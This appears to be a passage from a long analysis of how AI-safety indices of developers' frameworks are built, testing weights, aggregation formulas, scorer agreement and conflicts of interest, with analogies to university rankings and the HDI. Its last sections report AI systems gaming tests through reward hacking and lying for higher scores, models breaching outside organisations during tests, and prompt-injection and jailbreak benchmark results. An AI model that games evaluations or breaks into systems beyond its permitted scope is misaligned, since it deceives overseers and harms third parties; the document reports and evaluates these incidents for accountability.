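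The result also depends on how wide a range of weights is tested. If each weight has to lie between 20% and 30%, Anthropic leads OpenAI in 98% of weightings and Meta leads Google DeepMind in all of them. With a range of 10% to 40%, the figures fall to 71% and 83%. A builder could therefore make a ranking look robust by testing it only against weights close to the published ones. The range needs its own justification, ideally based on the weights that people who disagree about the subject would choose. A company's critics, its own safety staff and a regulator could each divide 100 points among the four dimensions, and the test could cover their answers. The OECD argues that ordinary voters are the right experts to set the weights at the highest level of an index, because that choice is political.

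Another way to present the same test is to give each developer's best and worst rank within the 15–35% range.

| Developer | Rank with equal weights | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1–2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Meta | 4 | 3–7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4–7 |
| Microsoft | 6= | 4–8 |
| Amazon | 6= | 5–7 |
| xAI | 8 | 6–9 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 8–9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10–11 |
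| Naver | 11 | 10–11 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 |

Seven of the twelve developers move by at most one place. Almost all the uncertainty is in the middle of the ranking, where Microsoft can be fourth or eighth. Some of the extreme ranks are very unlikely. Meta and Google DeepMind fall to seventh only if Amazon passes them, which happens at one edge of the range of weights and by 0.05 points.

### The same question about universities

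University rankings have had a tougher test of this kind. In *Higher Education Rankings*, Saisana and D'Hombres (2008) examined Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Academic Ranking of World Universities and the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, two of the best known. They took the 88 universities that were in the top 100 of the first and the top 200 of the second in 2007, pooled the two rankings' twelve indicators, and recalculated each university's position in 130 scenarios. Some scenarios left out an indicator, others changed the weights or the formula for combining the scores, and many changed several things at once.

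Harvard finished in the top five in every scenario, and Cambridge in 98% of them. But results for about 50 of the 88 universities were so scattered that Saisana and D'Hombres concluded that these universities had no meaningful rank. The University of California, Santa Barbara, had a median rank of 62, but no band of five places contained it in more than 18% of the scenarios. They also found that the published ranks of 33 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 26 in the British one were artefacts of the particular indicators, weights and formula used. These universities were already an elite, and they expected ranks further down to be even less certain.

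As in the university study, ranks in SaferAI's table change little at the top and bottom and more in the middle, but the table seems more stable overall, with seven of twelve developers almost fixed. This is partly because the ranges above come from changing only the weights and keeping SaferAI's dimensions, scale and weighted mean. Dropping risk treatment moves xAI up to fifth and Microsoft down to ninth, both outside their ranges in the table. Varying everything at once, as the university study did, would widen most of the ranges. There were also 88 universities, with scores closer together, so a small change in score could move one many places.

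Saisana and D'Hombres recommend that every university ranking include a test like theirs, and that compilers publish a range of ranks for each university instead of a single rank. They also found that the assumptions mattered much less when they used all twelve indicators than when they used either ranking's own set, because the two sets overlapped only moderately and together covered more of what universities do.

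In a later paper, *Rickety numbers*, Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011) found that conclusions about individual universities and countries were unsound, but comparisons between whole regions, such as Europe, the United States and China, held up better. Groups are also more stable than individual ranks in SaferAI's table. Varying the weights within the 15–35% range can change which developer leads, but it can't move any developer into or out of the top two or the bottom three.

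## Whether strength in one dimension may offset weakness in another

All the weightings tested so far kept the weighted mean. Under that rule, xAI, which scores 5% for risk treatment, could tie with Microsoft and Amazon by raising its governance score from 16% to 24%, without adding any safeguards. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, call this property compensability, the possibility of offsetting a disadvantage on some variables with a large enough advantage on another. Their example is an environmental index in which clean air makes up for a loss of drinking water. Changing the weights only changes how large an advantage is needed to offset a given disadvantage. To prevent the offsetting, an index builder has to change the formula.

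### Chains and layers

Whether it is a fault for an index to let strengths offset weaknesses depends on how the parts of a framework work together. Suppose two developers each have two safeguards. The first developer's safeguards each have a 50% chance of working, while the second developer's have a 90% and a 10% chance, so both developers average 50%.

If the safeguards form a chain, so that both have to work, the even developer is safer:

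0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

If they are layers, so that harm occurs only when both fail, these become the chances of harm, and the uneven developer is safer:

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, against (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09

The arithmetic treats failures as independent, and SaferAI's scores aren't probabilities, so the example only shows which way each structure pushes.

Much of a safety framework seems to depend on the steps before it. Stelling and colleagues expect a company to base each threshold and its paired protection on an analysis of how harm could occur. If nobody identifies a danger, it has no threshold, so nothing triggers the protection. Microsoft scores 28% for risk treatment but 7% for risk identification, so its protections may not cover dangers it never looked for.

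Other parts of a framework are closer to substitutes for one another. A company can argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, that its controls would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Any one of these arguments could be enough with strong evidence. Stelling and colleagues also accept that an outside audit can partly replace firm public promises, because the auditor can verify what the company does. That is why SaferAI sometimes takes the higher of two scores instead of averaging them.

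It is hardest to decide whether strong governance may offset weak safeguards. Nobody can list every safeguard in advance, and a board with real authority could order protections that the document didn't foresee. But a board can act only on what it learns from the company's tests and thresholds, and if the framework requires little, an audit will confirm only that the company met those few requirements. For an index of documents, the case against offsetting seems stronger, because a reader can assess a written safeguard now but has to trust a board to devise a missing one later.

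### Four aggregation rules

With s for a developer's score on a dimension and w for that dimension's weight, four common rules are:

- Arithmetic mean: A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄
- Geometric mean: G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃ × s₄^w₄, which with equal weights is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together
- Minimum: M = the lowest of s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄
- Required floors: A if every score is at least f, and no rank otherwise

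They differ in what xAI would have to do to catch Amazon if it improved on only one dimension.

| Rule, with equal weights | By governance alone (now 16%) | By risk treatment alone (now 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24% | 13% |
| Geometric mean | about 39% | about 12% |
| Minimum | impossible | 11% |
| Floor of 10%, then arithmetic mean | impossible | 13% |

The geometric mean still allows compensation but makes it expensive where a developer is weak. In an arithmetic mean, weights act as a fixed exchange rate. In a geometric mean the rate also depends on the developer's own scores, and for a small loss on dimension A the gain needed on B is:

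gain needed on B per point lost on A = (w_A / w_B) × (s_B / s_A)

For xAI, a small loss on risk treatment therefore costs 22/5, or 4.4, times as much as the same loss on risk identification.

The next table applies all four rules to the rounded scores in SaferAI's March 2026 table. Those scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3.0. Ranks are in brackets.

| Developer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Floor of 10%, then arithmetic mean |
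|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 (1) | 32.4 (2) | 21 (2) | 34.3 (1) |
| OpenAI | 33.3 (2) | 33.0 (1) | 28 (1) | 33.3 (2) |
| G42 | 24.3 (3) | 23.0 (3) | 17 (3) | 24.3 (3) |
| Meta | 21.3 (4) | 20.8 (4) | 15 (4) | 21.3 (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 20.3 (5) | 19.2 (5) | 11 (5=) | 20.3 (5) |
| Microsoft | 18.0 (6=) | 15.7 (7) | 7 (9=) | below the floor |
| Amazon | 18.0 (6=) | 17.3 (6) | 11 (5=) | 18.0 (6) |
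| xAI | 16.0 (8) | 13.9 (9) | 5 (11=) | below the floor |
| NVIDIA | 15.5 (9) | 14.9 (8) | 11 (5=) | 15.5 (7) |
| Magic | 11.0 (10) | 10.8 (10) | 8 (8) | below the floor |
| Naver | 9.8 (11) | 9.0 (11) | 7 (9=) | below the floor |
| Cohere | 7.8 (12) | 7.4 (12) | 5 (11=) | below the floor |

The geometric mean reverses two pairs. OpenAI passes Anthropic, and NVIDIA passes xAI. An approximation shows why:

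G ≈ A − σ² / 2A

Here σ² is the variance of the developer's four scores, so the geometric mean is roughly the arithmetic mean minus a penalty for unevenness. The penalty is 1.9 points for Anthropic, whose scores run from 21% to 49%, and 0.2 points for OpenAI, whose scores run from 28% to 38%. Using unrounded scores could undo either reversal, but only if most of the rounding had favoured the same company.

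The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means:

P = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + s₃^p + s₄^p) / 4)^(1/p)

The power mean is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic when p falls below about 0.4, so an index builder who wants to allow only slightly less compensation between dimensions than SaferAI does would still put Anthropic first. Mariani (2024) compared power means on the 2019 Human Development Index and found that the geometric mean's ranking was the closest to those of the other power means. The geometric mean is therefore a fair compromise for someone with no strong view about p.

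### Where the stricter rules go wrong

OpenAI ranks above Anthropic when developers are compared by their lowest score, 28% to 21%, but that comparison is valid only if a given score means the same on every dimension. Both leaders score lowest on risk analysis, where scores are low across the industry. If each score is instead divided by the best score on its dimension, Anthropic ranks higher, with a lowest score of 75% (21/28, for risk analysis) to OpenAI's 71% (35/49, for governance). The geometric mean avoids this problem, because dividing everyone's scores on a dimension by the same number doesn't change the ranking it produces.

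The minimum also ignores three quarters of the scores. OpenAI could cut its risk treatment from 38% to 28% and lose nothing.

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Minimum-maximum scaling would give Microsoft, xAI, Naver and Cohere at least one zero each, so all four would tie for last. On SaferAI's original scale, no developer scores zero on a whole dimension, but zeros are common among the 65 indicators. A geometric mean of the indicators would give all twelve developers a total of zero, because all twelve score zero on three of them. Using the geometric mean only to combine the dimensions would still let strong scores offset weak ones within each dimension. Anthropic, for instance, scores 26% for risk identification despite scoring 0% for seeking unknown risks, which is part of that dimension.

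Floors are easy to explain and suit a regulator who wants to treat some protection as indispensable. Their weakness is that a small difference in score can determine whether a developer is ranked at all. Microsoft is unranked with 7% for risk identification, but three more percentage points would put it in sixth place, ahead of Amazon. The result also depends heavily on where the builder sets the floor. Anthropic ranks first with any floor up to 21%, but a floor of 22% excludes it and leaves only OpenAI, and a floor of 50% excludes every developer.

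### The Human Development Index

The best-known argument over compensation concerns the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. In 2010 it moved from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives both formulas, which in simpler notation are:

old HDI = (L + S + Y) / 3

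new HDI = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

L, S and Y are scores for life expectancy, schooling and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The income score uses the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar raises it less in a richer country.

Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country hit by a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic, should put more emphasis on health than it did before, but that an arithmetic mean gives an improvement in health the same value as before the crisis.

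In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) calculated how much income per person would have to rise under the new formula to offset a one-year fall in life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, the figure was $0.51 a year. In Liberia it was $5.51, and in the richest countries about $9,000. A policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean life by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore improve the country's score. The highest valuation was more than 17,000 times the lowest, though average incomes differed by a factor of only 460.

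The formulas show where the gap comes from. With k for a constant that depends on the scales:

value of a year under an arithmetic mean = k × income

value of a year under a geometric mean = k × income × Y / L

The logarithm alone makes the value proportional to income, which accounts for the factor of 460. The geometric mean also multiplies the value by Y/L, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 37 because Zimbabwe's income score is close to zero. A rule that values health more where it is scarce, as in Rodríguez's country with poor health, must also treat income this way, as in Ravallion's country with almost no income.

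Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities, the conditions people have for pursuing a meaningful life, and so doesn't set a price on longevity. He argued that income adds very little to capabilities once people have food, shelter and clothing, so its contribution in poor countries looks enormous by comparison. This explains only the part of the gap that comes from the logarithm, which the old index also had. Ravallion answered in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that the weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries. He also asked why anyone who thought trade-offs irrelevant would care how far one dimension can substitute for another, since that is a question about trade-offs.

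Ravallion agreed that the arithmetic mean's perfect substitution was a fault, and he proposed a formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty that also limits substitution. Anand calls his criticism "compelling". But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* reports that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, while the HDI produces more sensible rankings. According to *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, the competing formulas rank countries similarly. Rodríguez's own figures also suggest this, since sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

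Ravallion's objection has less force against a geometric mean of SaferAI's four dimensions. The most extreme exchange rate between dimensions within any framework is xAI's, at 4.4 to 1, and many readers would welcome a rule that rewarded xAI most for improving protection. The objection would be more serious if a new entrant scored close to zero on one dimension. Going from 1% to 2% on that dimension would raise its total by 19%, so adding a single vague sentence could raise the total more than a serious improvement on another dimension.

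### Comparing developers two at a time

Munda and Nardo prefer to abandon averaging. They argue that weights in a weighted mean act as exchange rates between dimensions, so an index builder who wants weights to express importance needs a non-compensatory rule. One such rule compares two developers at a time. Each developer gets the full weight of every dimension on which it is ahead, regardless of the size of the lead, and the one with the higher total wins.

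With equal weights, Google DeepMind beats G42 because it scores higher on three of the four dimensions, although G42's arithmetic mean is four points higher. The comparison ignores the size of each lead, so G42's 27-point lead on governance counts for no more than Google DeepMind's 3-point lead on risk analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI tie, with each ahead on two dimensions, and 13 other pairs also tie. xAI ties with six developers, ranging from G42 in third place to Naver in eleventh.

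Unequal weights break some of the ties but can create a worse problem. Suppose governance carries 40% and the other three dimensions 20% each.

| Winner | Loser | Dimensions on which the winner leads | Weight behind the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Amazon | Risk identification (14 to 11), governance (23 to 22) | 60% |
| Amazon | Meta | Risk treatment (23 to 20), governance (22 to 15) | 60% |
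| Meta | NVIDIA | Risk identification (23 to 14), risk analysis (27 to 11), risk treatment (20 to 14) | 60% |

Each of the three developers beats one rival and loses to the other, so the comparisons form a cycle and give no ranking. Such cycles can also occur in elections, where a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For these developers, the cycle occurs whenever governance has between 25% and 50% of the weight and the other dimensions share the rest equally.

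A common fix is to compare every possible order and keep the one whose pairwise rankings have the most total weight in support. When governance has a weight of 40%, this method doesn't produce a single ranking, because three of the six possible orders tie for best. At 45%, it ranks NVIDIA first, Amazon second and Meta third, the reverse of the order by weighted mean. NVIDIA ranks above Amazon because it leads by three points on one dimension and one point on another, even though it trails by five and nine points on the other two.

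Munda and Nardo acknowledge that pairwise rules may lose information about how large the differences are. But these rules don't require the steps on a scale to be equal, which is useful when the scores are grades for vague prose. A one-point lead in SaferAI's table is mostly noise, though, and counting it as a full win makes the ranking more sensitive to small scoring decisions. A builder could treat leads below, say, five points as ties. NVIDIA would then lose to Amazon, which is five points ahead on risk analysis and nine on risk treatment, and the cycle would disappear.

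### A profile instead of a total

The index's builder can also publish the four dimension scores without a total. Readers would see that OpenAI and Anthropic each lead on two dimensions and that xAI's framework offers almost no protection. Nobody would have to decide how far committees can make up for weak safeguards. Half the pairs of developers would still have a clear order, because one developer in each of those pairs scores at least as high as the other on all four dimensions.

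Without an overall score, readers would lose the quick answer that is much of the reason they read indices. Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, attribute the HDI's popularity partly to its simplicity as an average of achievements in health, education and income. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) write that composite indicators give a big picture that is easier to interpret than a trend in many separate indicators, and that they attract public interest. A developer ranked last also faces more pressure than one with mixed scores, whose press office can publicize the best ones.

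People can still make their own total when an index leaves it out. A journalist who wants a winner will probably average the four columns, which weights them equally and lets a high score in one fully offset a low score in another, without anyone having defended either choice. Other readers will weigh the dimensions in their heads, so no one can check their weights.

Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) offer a compromise by giving each Italian region an interval for its well-being instead of one number, based on how far its indicators may compensate for each other. For SaferAI's table, such an interval could run from a developer's minimum score to its arithmetic mean. The interval would be 28 to 33 for OpenAI, 21 to 34 for Anthropic, 5 to 16 for xAI and 11 to 16 for NVIDIA. Unlike a single number, the interval's width shows how much a developer's total depends on strengths making up for weaknesses.

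Even when the four dimensions are reported separately, a good deal of offsetting remains within each one, because each score is a weighted mean of between 9 and 21 indicators. G42's 38% for governance, for example, includes 90% for its risk committee, and readers would have to look at all 20 indicators in the dimension to see what the 90% offsets.

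## Testing an index for scoring error and for agreement with conduct

The calculations so far changed SaferAI's dimensions, scales, weights and aggregation rule but took its 780 scores as correct. Other careful raters might have assigned some of those scores differently. Even perfect scores would describe only documents, so it also matters whether developers with high scores behave differently from those with low ones.

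### How far a few scores can move a total

If all 65 indicators had equal weight, each would carry about 1.5% of the total. Raising one score from 25% to 50% would then add:

25 × 1/65 = 0.38 points

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point in SaferAI's March 2026 table, which scores version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy rather than version 3.0. Three 25-point changes to indicator scores in OpenAI's favour would erase that lead. One would be enough on coverage of known risks, the indicator with the largest weight, where a 25-point change is worth 1.25 points overall.

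Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25% ("partially addressed") and 50% ("moderately addressed") is not always sharp. One could reasonably dispute the 50% they give xAI's promise to halt development, since xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down. Scoring that promise at 25% would lower xAI's total from 16.0 to 15.2, below NVIDIA's 15.5.

Random errors partly cancel out over 65 indicators. Suppose one score in six is wrong by a 25-point step, up or down with equal probability. The error in a single score then has a standard deviation, s, of about 10 points, and the error in the gap between two developers has a standard deviation of:

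s × √(2 × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₆₅²))

With equal weights for the four dimensions and for the indicators within each, this comes to about 1.9 points, and SaferAI's less even weights would make it somewhat larger. If the true gap between two developers is one point, errors of this size put the wrong one ahead about 30% of the time. The chance falls to about 6% for a three-point gap, like G42's lead over Meta, and to practically zero for a nine-point gap, like OpenAI's lead over G42.

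The one-in-six rate is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against the paper's two sets of figures, which differ by three or four points on some dimensions. A four-point difference on one dimension changes a developer's total by one point.

Scoring errors on different indicators cancel out only if they are independent. A scorer who is equally strict with every company doesn't affect the ranking, but one who reads a particular company's vague sentences charitably can raise its rank. If the charitable reading adds an average of two points to the company's indicator scores, its overall score also rises by two points, and adding more indicators won't remove the error.

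### How the two organisations check their scorers

SaferAI's team reviewed and revised its first scores until few disagreements remained. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected indicators and rechecked the other companies' scores.

That should make the scores consistent. But people who have talked their way to agreement may have started far apart, and Stelling and colleagues don't report how often they first disagreed. A stronger check would have two people score the same frameworks separately. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

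κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because so many of the scores are low. Suppose two scorers record only whether a framework mentions each point, and each marks 70% of the points as absent. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the points by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52, so they are only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. For SaferAI's seven levels, a weighted kappa would treat scores of 25% and 50% as a less serious disagreement than scores of 0% and 75%.

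Anyone could run this experiment, because the frameworks and SaferAI's checklists are public. A random sample of a hundred scores would give a useful estimate. The new scorers would have to score the frameworks without seeing SaferAI's published reasoning, because it might sway them.

An outsider can't do the same for the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. A company's C might mean everyone gave it a C, or half the reviewers gave it a B and half a D. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they deal with, but the Institute could publish the spread of grades without naming the reviewers.

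The spread in reviewers' grades could be large enough to matter. Suppose five reviewers grade a dimension and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, roughly two steps on the letter scale. The average then has a standard error of 0.7/√5, or 0.31, about one step. If the errors on the six dimensions are independent, the overall score has a standard error of about 0.13.

Z.ai scores 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. With five reviewers per dimension, a single reviewer could close that gap by moving one company by one ordinary step, such as from a C- to a C, on one dimension:

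0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01

Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are also at least as high as Z.ai's on every dimension, and higher on governance, where it has a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai's lead must therefore come from decimals that the Institute doesn't publish. The Institute's questionnaire may also have contributed, because Z.ai returned it and Alibaba Cloud didn't, and returning it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, full marks on that indicator would in effect add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, which is seven times Z.ai's lead.

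Reviewers grade only the dimensions they know about, so the panel's strictness may also vary between dimensions. The Institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest area. That may well be right, but the reviewers who graded it could also have been stricter than the rest, which would lower every company's grade and leave the ranking mostly unchanged.

### Conflicts of interest

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which could have raised G42's score if the scorers read familiar sentences generously. Readers can check for this in the published quotations and reasons. If about eight of G42's scores, each of average weight, were one 25-point step too high, correcting them would put G42 behind Meta.

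The framework's writers may also have known what SaferAI looks for. If so, G42's third place would partly reflect good advice about the criteria, even if the scoring were entirely fair. Publishing the reasons for each score doesn't correct this. SaferAI could ask outsiders to score G42, which would address any generosity in its own reading of the framework, or it could publish the ranking with and without G42. Leaving G42 out wouldn't change the order of the other eleven under a weighted mean.

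The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Some of them have public positions on questions the index grades. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator is a company's record on AI legislation. Having a view isn't a conflict of interest, and experts without views would be hard to find. But readers could better judge how reviewers' views affect the grades if the Institute disclosed who graded which dimension.

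### Testing all the choices together

An index builder's choices can reinforce each other, so testing them one at a time can understate the uncertainty. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola described a joint test in 2005. For SaferAI's table it would have four steps:

1. List the defensible options for each choice: which dimensions to include, which scale to use, what range of weights to allow, which aggregation rule to apply, and how wrong each score might be.
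2. Pick one option for every choice at random and calculate the ranking.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and record each developer's rank every time.
4. Divide the variance of each developer's rank among the choices.

The last step can use the main effect, S, with y now standing for a developer's rank and x for a choice, such as the scale. S is then the share of the variance in rank that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on x. It misses effects that appear only when two choices coincide. Using a geometric mean, for instance, makes much more difference after minimum-maximum scaling, which gives four developers a zero on at least one dimension. A second formula includes these combined effects:

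T = E(V(y | every choice except x)) / V(y)

T is the average share that remains when every choice except x is fixed. T minus S is the part of x's influence that depends on the other choices.

A full test needs a computer, but a small version can be worked out by hand. It uses Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in points and varies only the scores and the weights. As before, one score in six is wrong by a 25-point step. Each dimension's weight can be anything from 15% to 35%, with all such weightings equally likely.

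| Source of variation | Share of the variance in Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|
| Scoring errors | 73% |
| Weights | 23% |
| The two in combination | 4% |

Anthropic leads in about 67% of these draws, compared with 80% when only the weights vary. If the geometric mean replaces the weighted mean in half the draws, that share falls to about 53%.

If one score in twenty were wrong, scoring errors and weights would matter about equally, and Anthropic would lead in about three quarters of the draws under a weighted mean. So the most useful next step for SaferAI's index may be to measure how well scorers agree, though most public argument about indices is about the weights.

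The result of a joint test also depends on the options in the first step. The table below groups the variants of SaferAI's index tried in earlier sections by which developer ranks first.

| What changes | Anthropic first | OpenAI first | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Published index | | |
| Dimensions | Without risk identification; without risk analysis; without risk treatment; identification and analysis merged; governance counted twice | Without risk governance | |
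| A single measure | Risk treatment; risk governance | Risk identification; risk analysis | Promise to halt (with Meta and xAI) |
| Scale | | Minimum-maximum; standardised; average rank | |
| Weights | Principal components; 80% of weightings within 15–35% | 30% each for identification and analysis, 20% each for the others; 20% of weightings within 15–35% | Benefit of the doubt |
| Aggregation rule | Floor of 10%; lowest score relative to the best on each dimension | Geometric mean; lowest score; floor of 22% | Pairwise comparison |

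All three alternative scales favour OpenAI for much the same reason: they shrink Anthropic's 14-point lead on governance relative to OpenAI's smaller leads elsewhere. Picking a winner by counting the entries in each column, or by drawing among the three scales with equal chances, would therefore count one argument three times. The promise to halt is the only variant in which a third developer shares first place.

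### Written rules and what businesses experience

Economists have tested whether one index of written rules, the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report, matches practice. The report ranked countries by how favourable their regulations were to companies. LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015) describes it as a composite index of 189 countries that relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries. In *Doing business in a deals world*, Kar, Pritchett and colleagues point out that the index measured what would happen if officials applied the rules as written.

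The Bank also ran the Enterprise Surveys, which asked managers how long they had actually waited for things like an operating licence, a construction permit or a shipment of imports. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the two sources on three broadly similar indicators and found that the legally required time was a poor guide to the times firms reported. They argue that where strict rules are weakly enforced, a regulation mainly gives firms and officials an opening to make a deal.

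In *Deals versus Rules*, an earlier paper on Africa, Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010) found almost no correlation between the *Doing Business* indicators and firms' survey answers. They also found a wider gap between rules and practice where the formal burden was heavier. Firms that avoided the official costs of complying still paid to do so.

If safety frameworks worked like licensing laws, the most demanding ones would differ most from what developers do. That may not be true, because an AI developer writes its own framework and can leave out whatever it doesn't intend to do, while a shopkeeper can't choose the licensing law. On the other hand, the developer also does most of the enforcing, whereas a licensing office isn't part of the business it regulates.

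The Future of Life Institute's reviewers consider the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but say the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The Institute also concludes that public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice.

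Nothing like the Enterprise Surveys exists for the whole AI industry. The Institute's questionnaire goes to the companies, so they report on their own conduct. A closer equivalent would be to ask outside testers whether they got the access and time that a framework promised, and staff whether a model ever crossed a threshold without the promised response.

### Broken promises and reported incidents

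Until someone runs such a survey, the most direct evidence comes from checking one promise at a time. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. They also report that a draft of the framework had specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of cyberattack skills. The final version, published after the model's release, left those thresholds out.

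xAI ranks eighth of twelve, so its conduct here fits its low position. SaferAI's method would have given it the same score if it had published the model card, however, because the scorers take every promise at face value. Removing the thresholds could lower xAI's score for having clear thresholds, but the score wouldn't show that a released model had already passed them.

The security incidents of 2026, by contrast, involved the two companies at the top of the table. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The same month, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models during misconfigured tests. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its July grades, which also put these two companies first, don't account for either disclosure.

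A count of incidents is as hard to interpret as an imprisonment rate, because it combines several things:

reported incidents = amount of risky activity × incidents per unit of activity × share disclosed

Suppose one company runs 10,000 tests with capable agents, has an incident in 0.1% of them and discloses 80% of its incidents, so it reports eight. A second company runs 1,000 tests, has an incident in 0.5% of them and discloses 20% of its incidents. It reports only one, although its incident rate is five times as high.

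All three terms probably push up the counts for Anthropic and OpenAI. A model has to be good at hacking before it can break into another organisation by accident. Companies that test such models heavily risk more accidents, and companies with strong reporting rules will publish more of them. The incidents are still evidence of failure, and they show that a company can top the table and have serious lapses in containment. They can't show whether those lapses are more or less frequent at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Magic or Cohere.

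An index that simply took off marks for each reported incident would also reward companies that don't report incidents. The Future of Life Institute partly avoids this by grading how a company responded to an incident and, separately, whether it reports serious incidents to governments.

### Tests of the models

Outside testers can give every company's models the same test, which removes some of the differences in exposure and disclosure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported how well four models' safeguards resisted attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards withstood every attack in the test, while testers got past xAI's and Google's at low cost.

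Gray Swan, an AI security company, compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The table shows SaferAI's scores alongside the results reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Lower percentages are better in the last two columns.

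| Developer | SaferAI's overall score | FAR.AI's test of safeguards | Rate of reward hacking | Success of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Withstood | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | Close behind Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | 33% | Withstood | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Failed | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| xAI | 16% | Failed | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | Not given |
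| NVIDIA | 16% | Not tested | Among the worst | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

FAR.AI's results and the rates of reward hacking both separate SaferAI's top two from the others. This mildly supports the index. If two of four companies passed FAR.AI's test by chance, they would be SaferAI's top two one time in six.

Prompt injection fits less well, because Google DeepMind has the best result. Its bad result for reward hacking comes from a different model, so a company's place can depend on which model the testers choose. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports that results vary considerably with the type of test. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's scenarios but comes third, behind two of Anthropic's models, in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking by the security company F5 Labs.

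The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, got similarly mixed results when they ran their own safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models resisted some attacks less well than its own and refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for false statements. These results are consistent with a one-point gap between the two developers, but also with many other rankings. Both companies described the exercise as an artificial stress test.

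In December 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a composite safety index in *Toward a safer future*. The index combines five evaluations and balances how often a model refuses harmful requests against how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If it measured only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. The index raises the same questions about weights and scope as SaferAI's. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

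The testing conditions also affect the comparison. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with any filters the developers run, but tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety filters. This is realistic, because an attacker with a copy of the model can leave the filters off. But a gap between an open and a closed model may then reflect the decision to release the weights more than the care taken in training.

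Conflicts of interest arise here too. Artificial Analysis launched a risk taxonomy with the index, and its partners on the taxonomy include Microsoft, NVIDIA and Naver, all of which SaferAI rates. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with NVIDIA. It says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and NVIDIA's model did come last for prompt injection.

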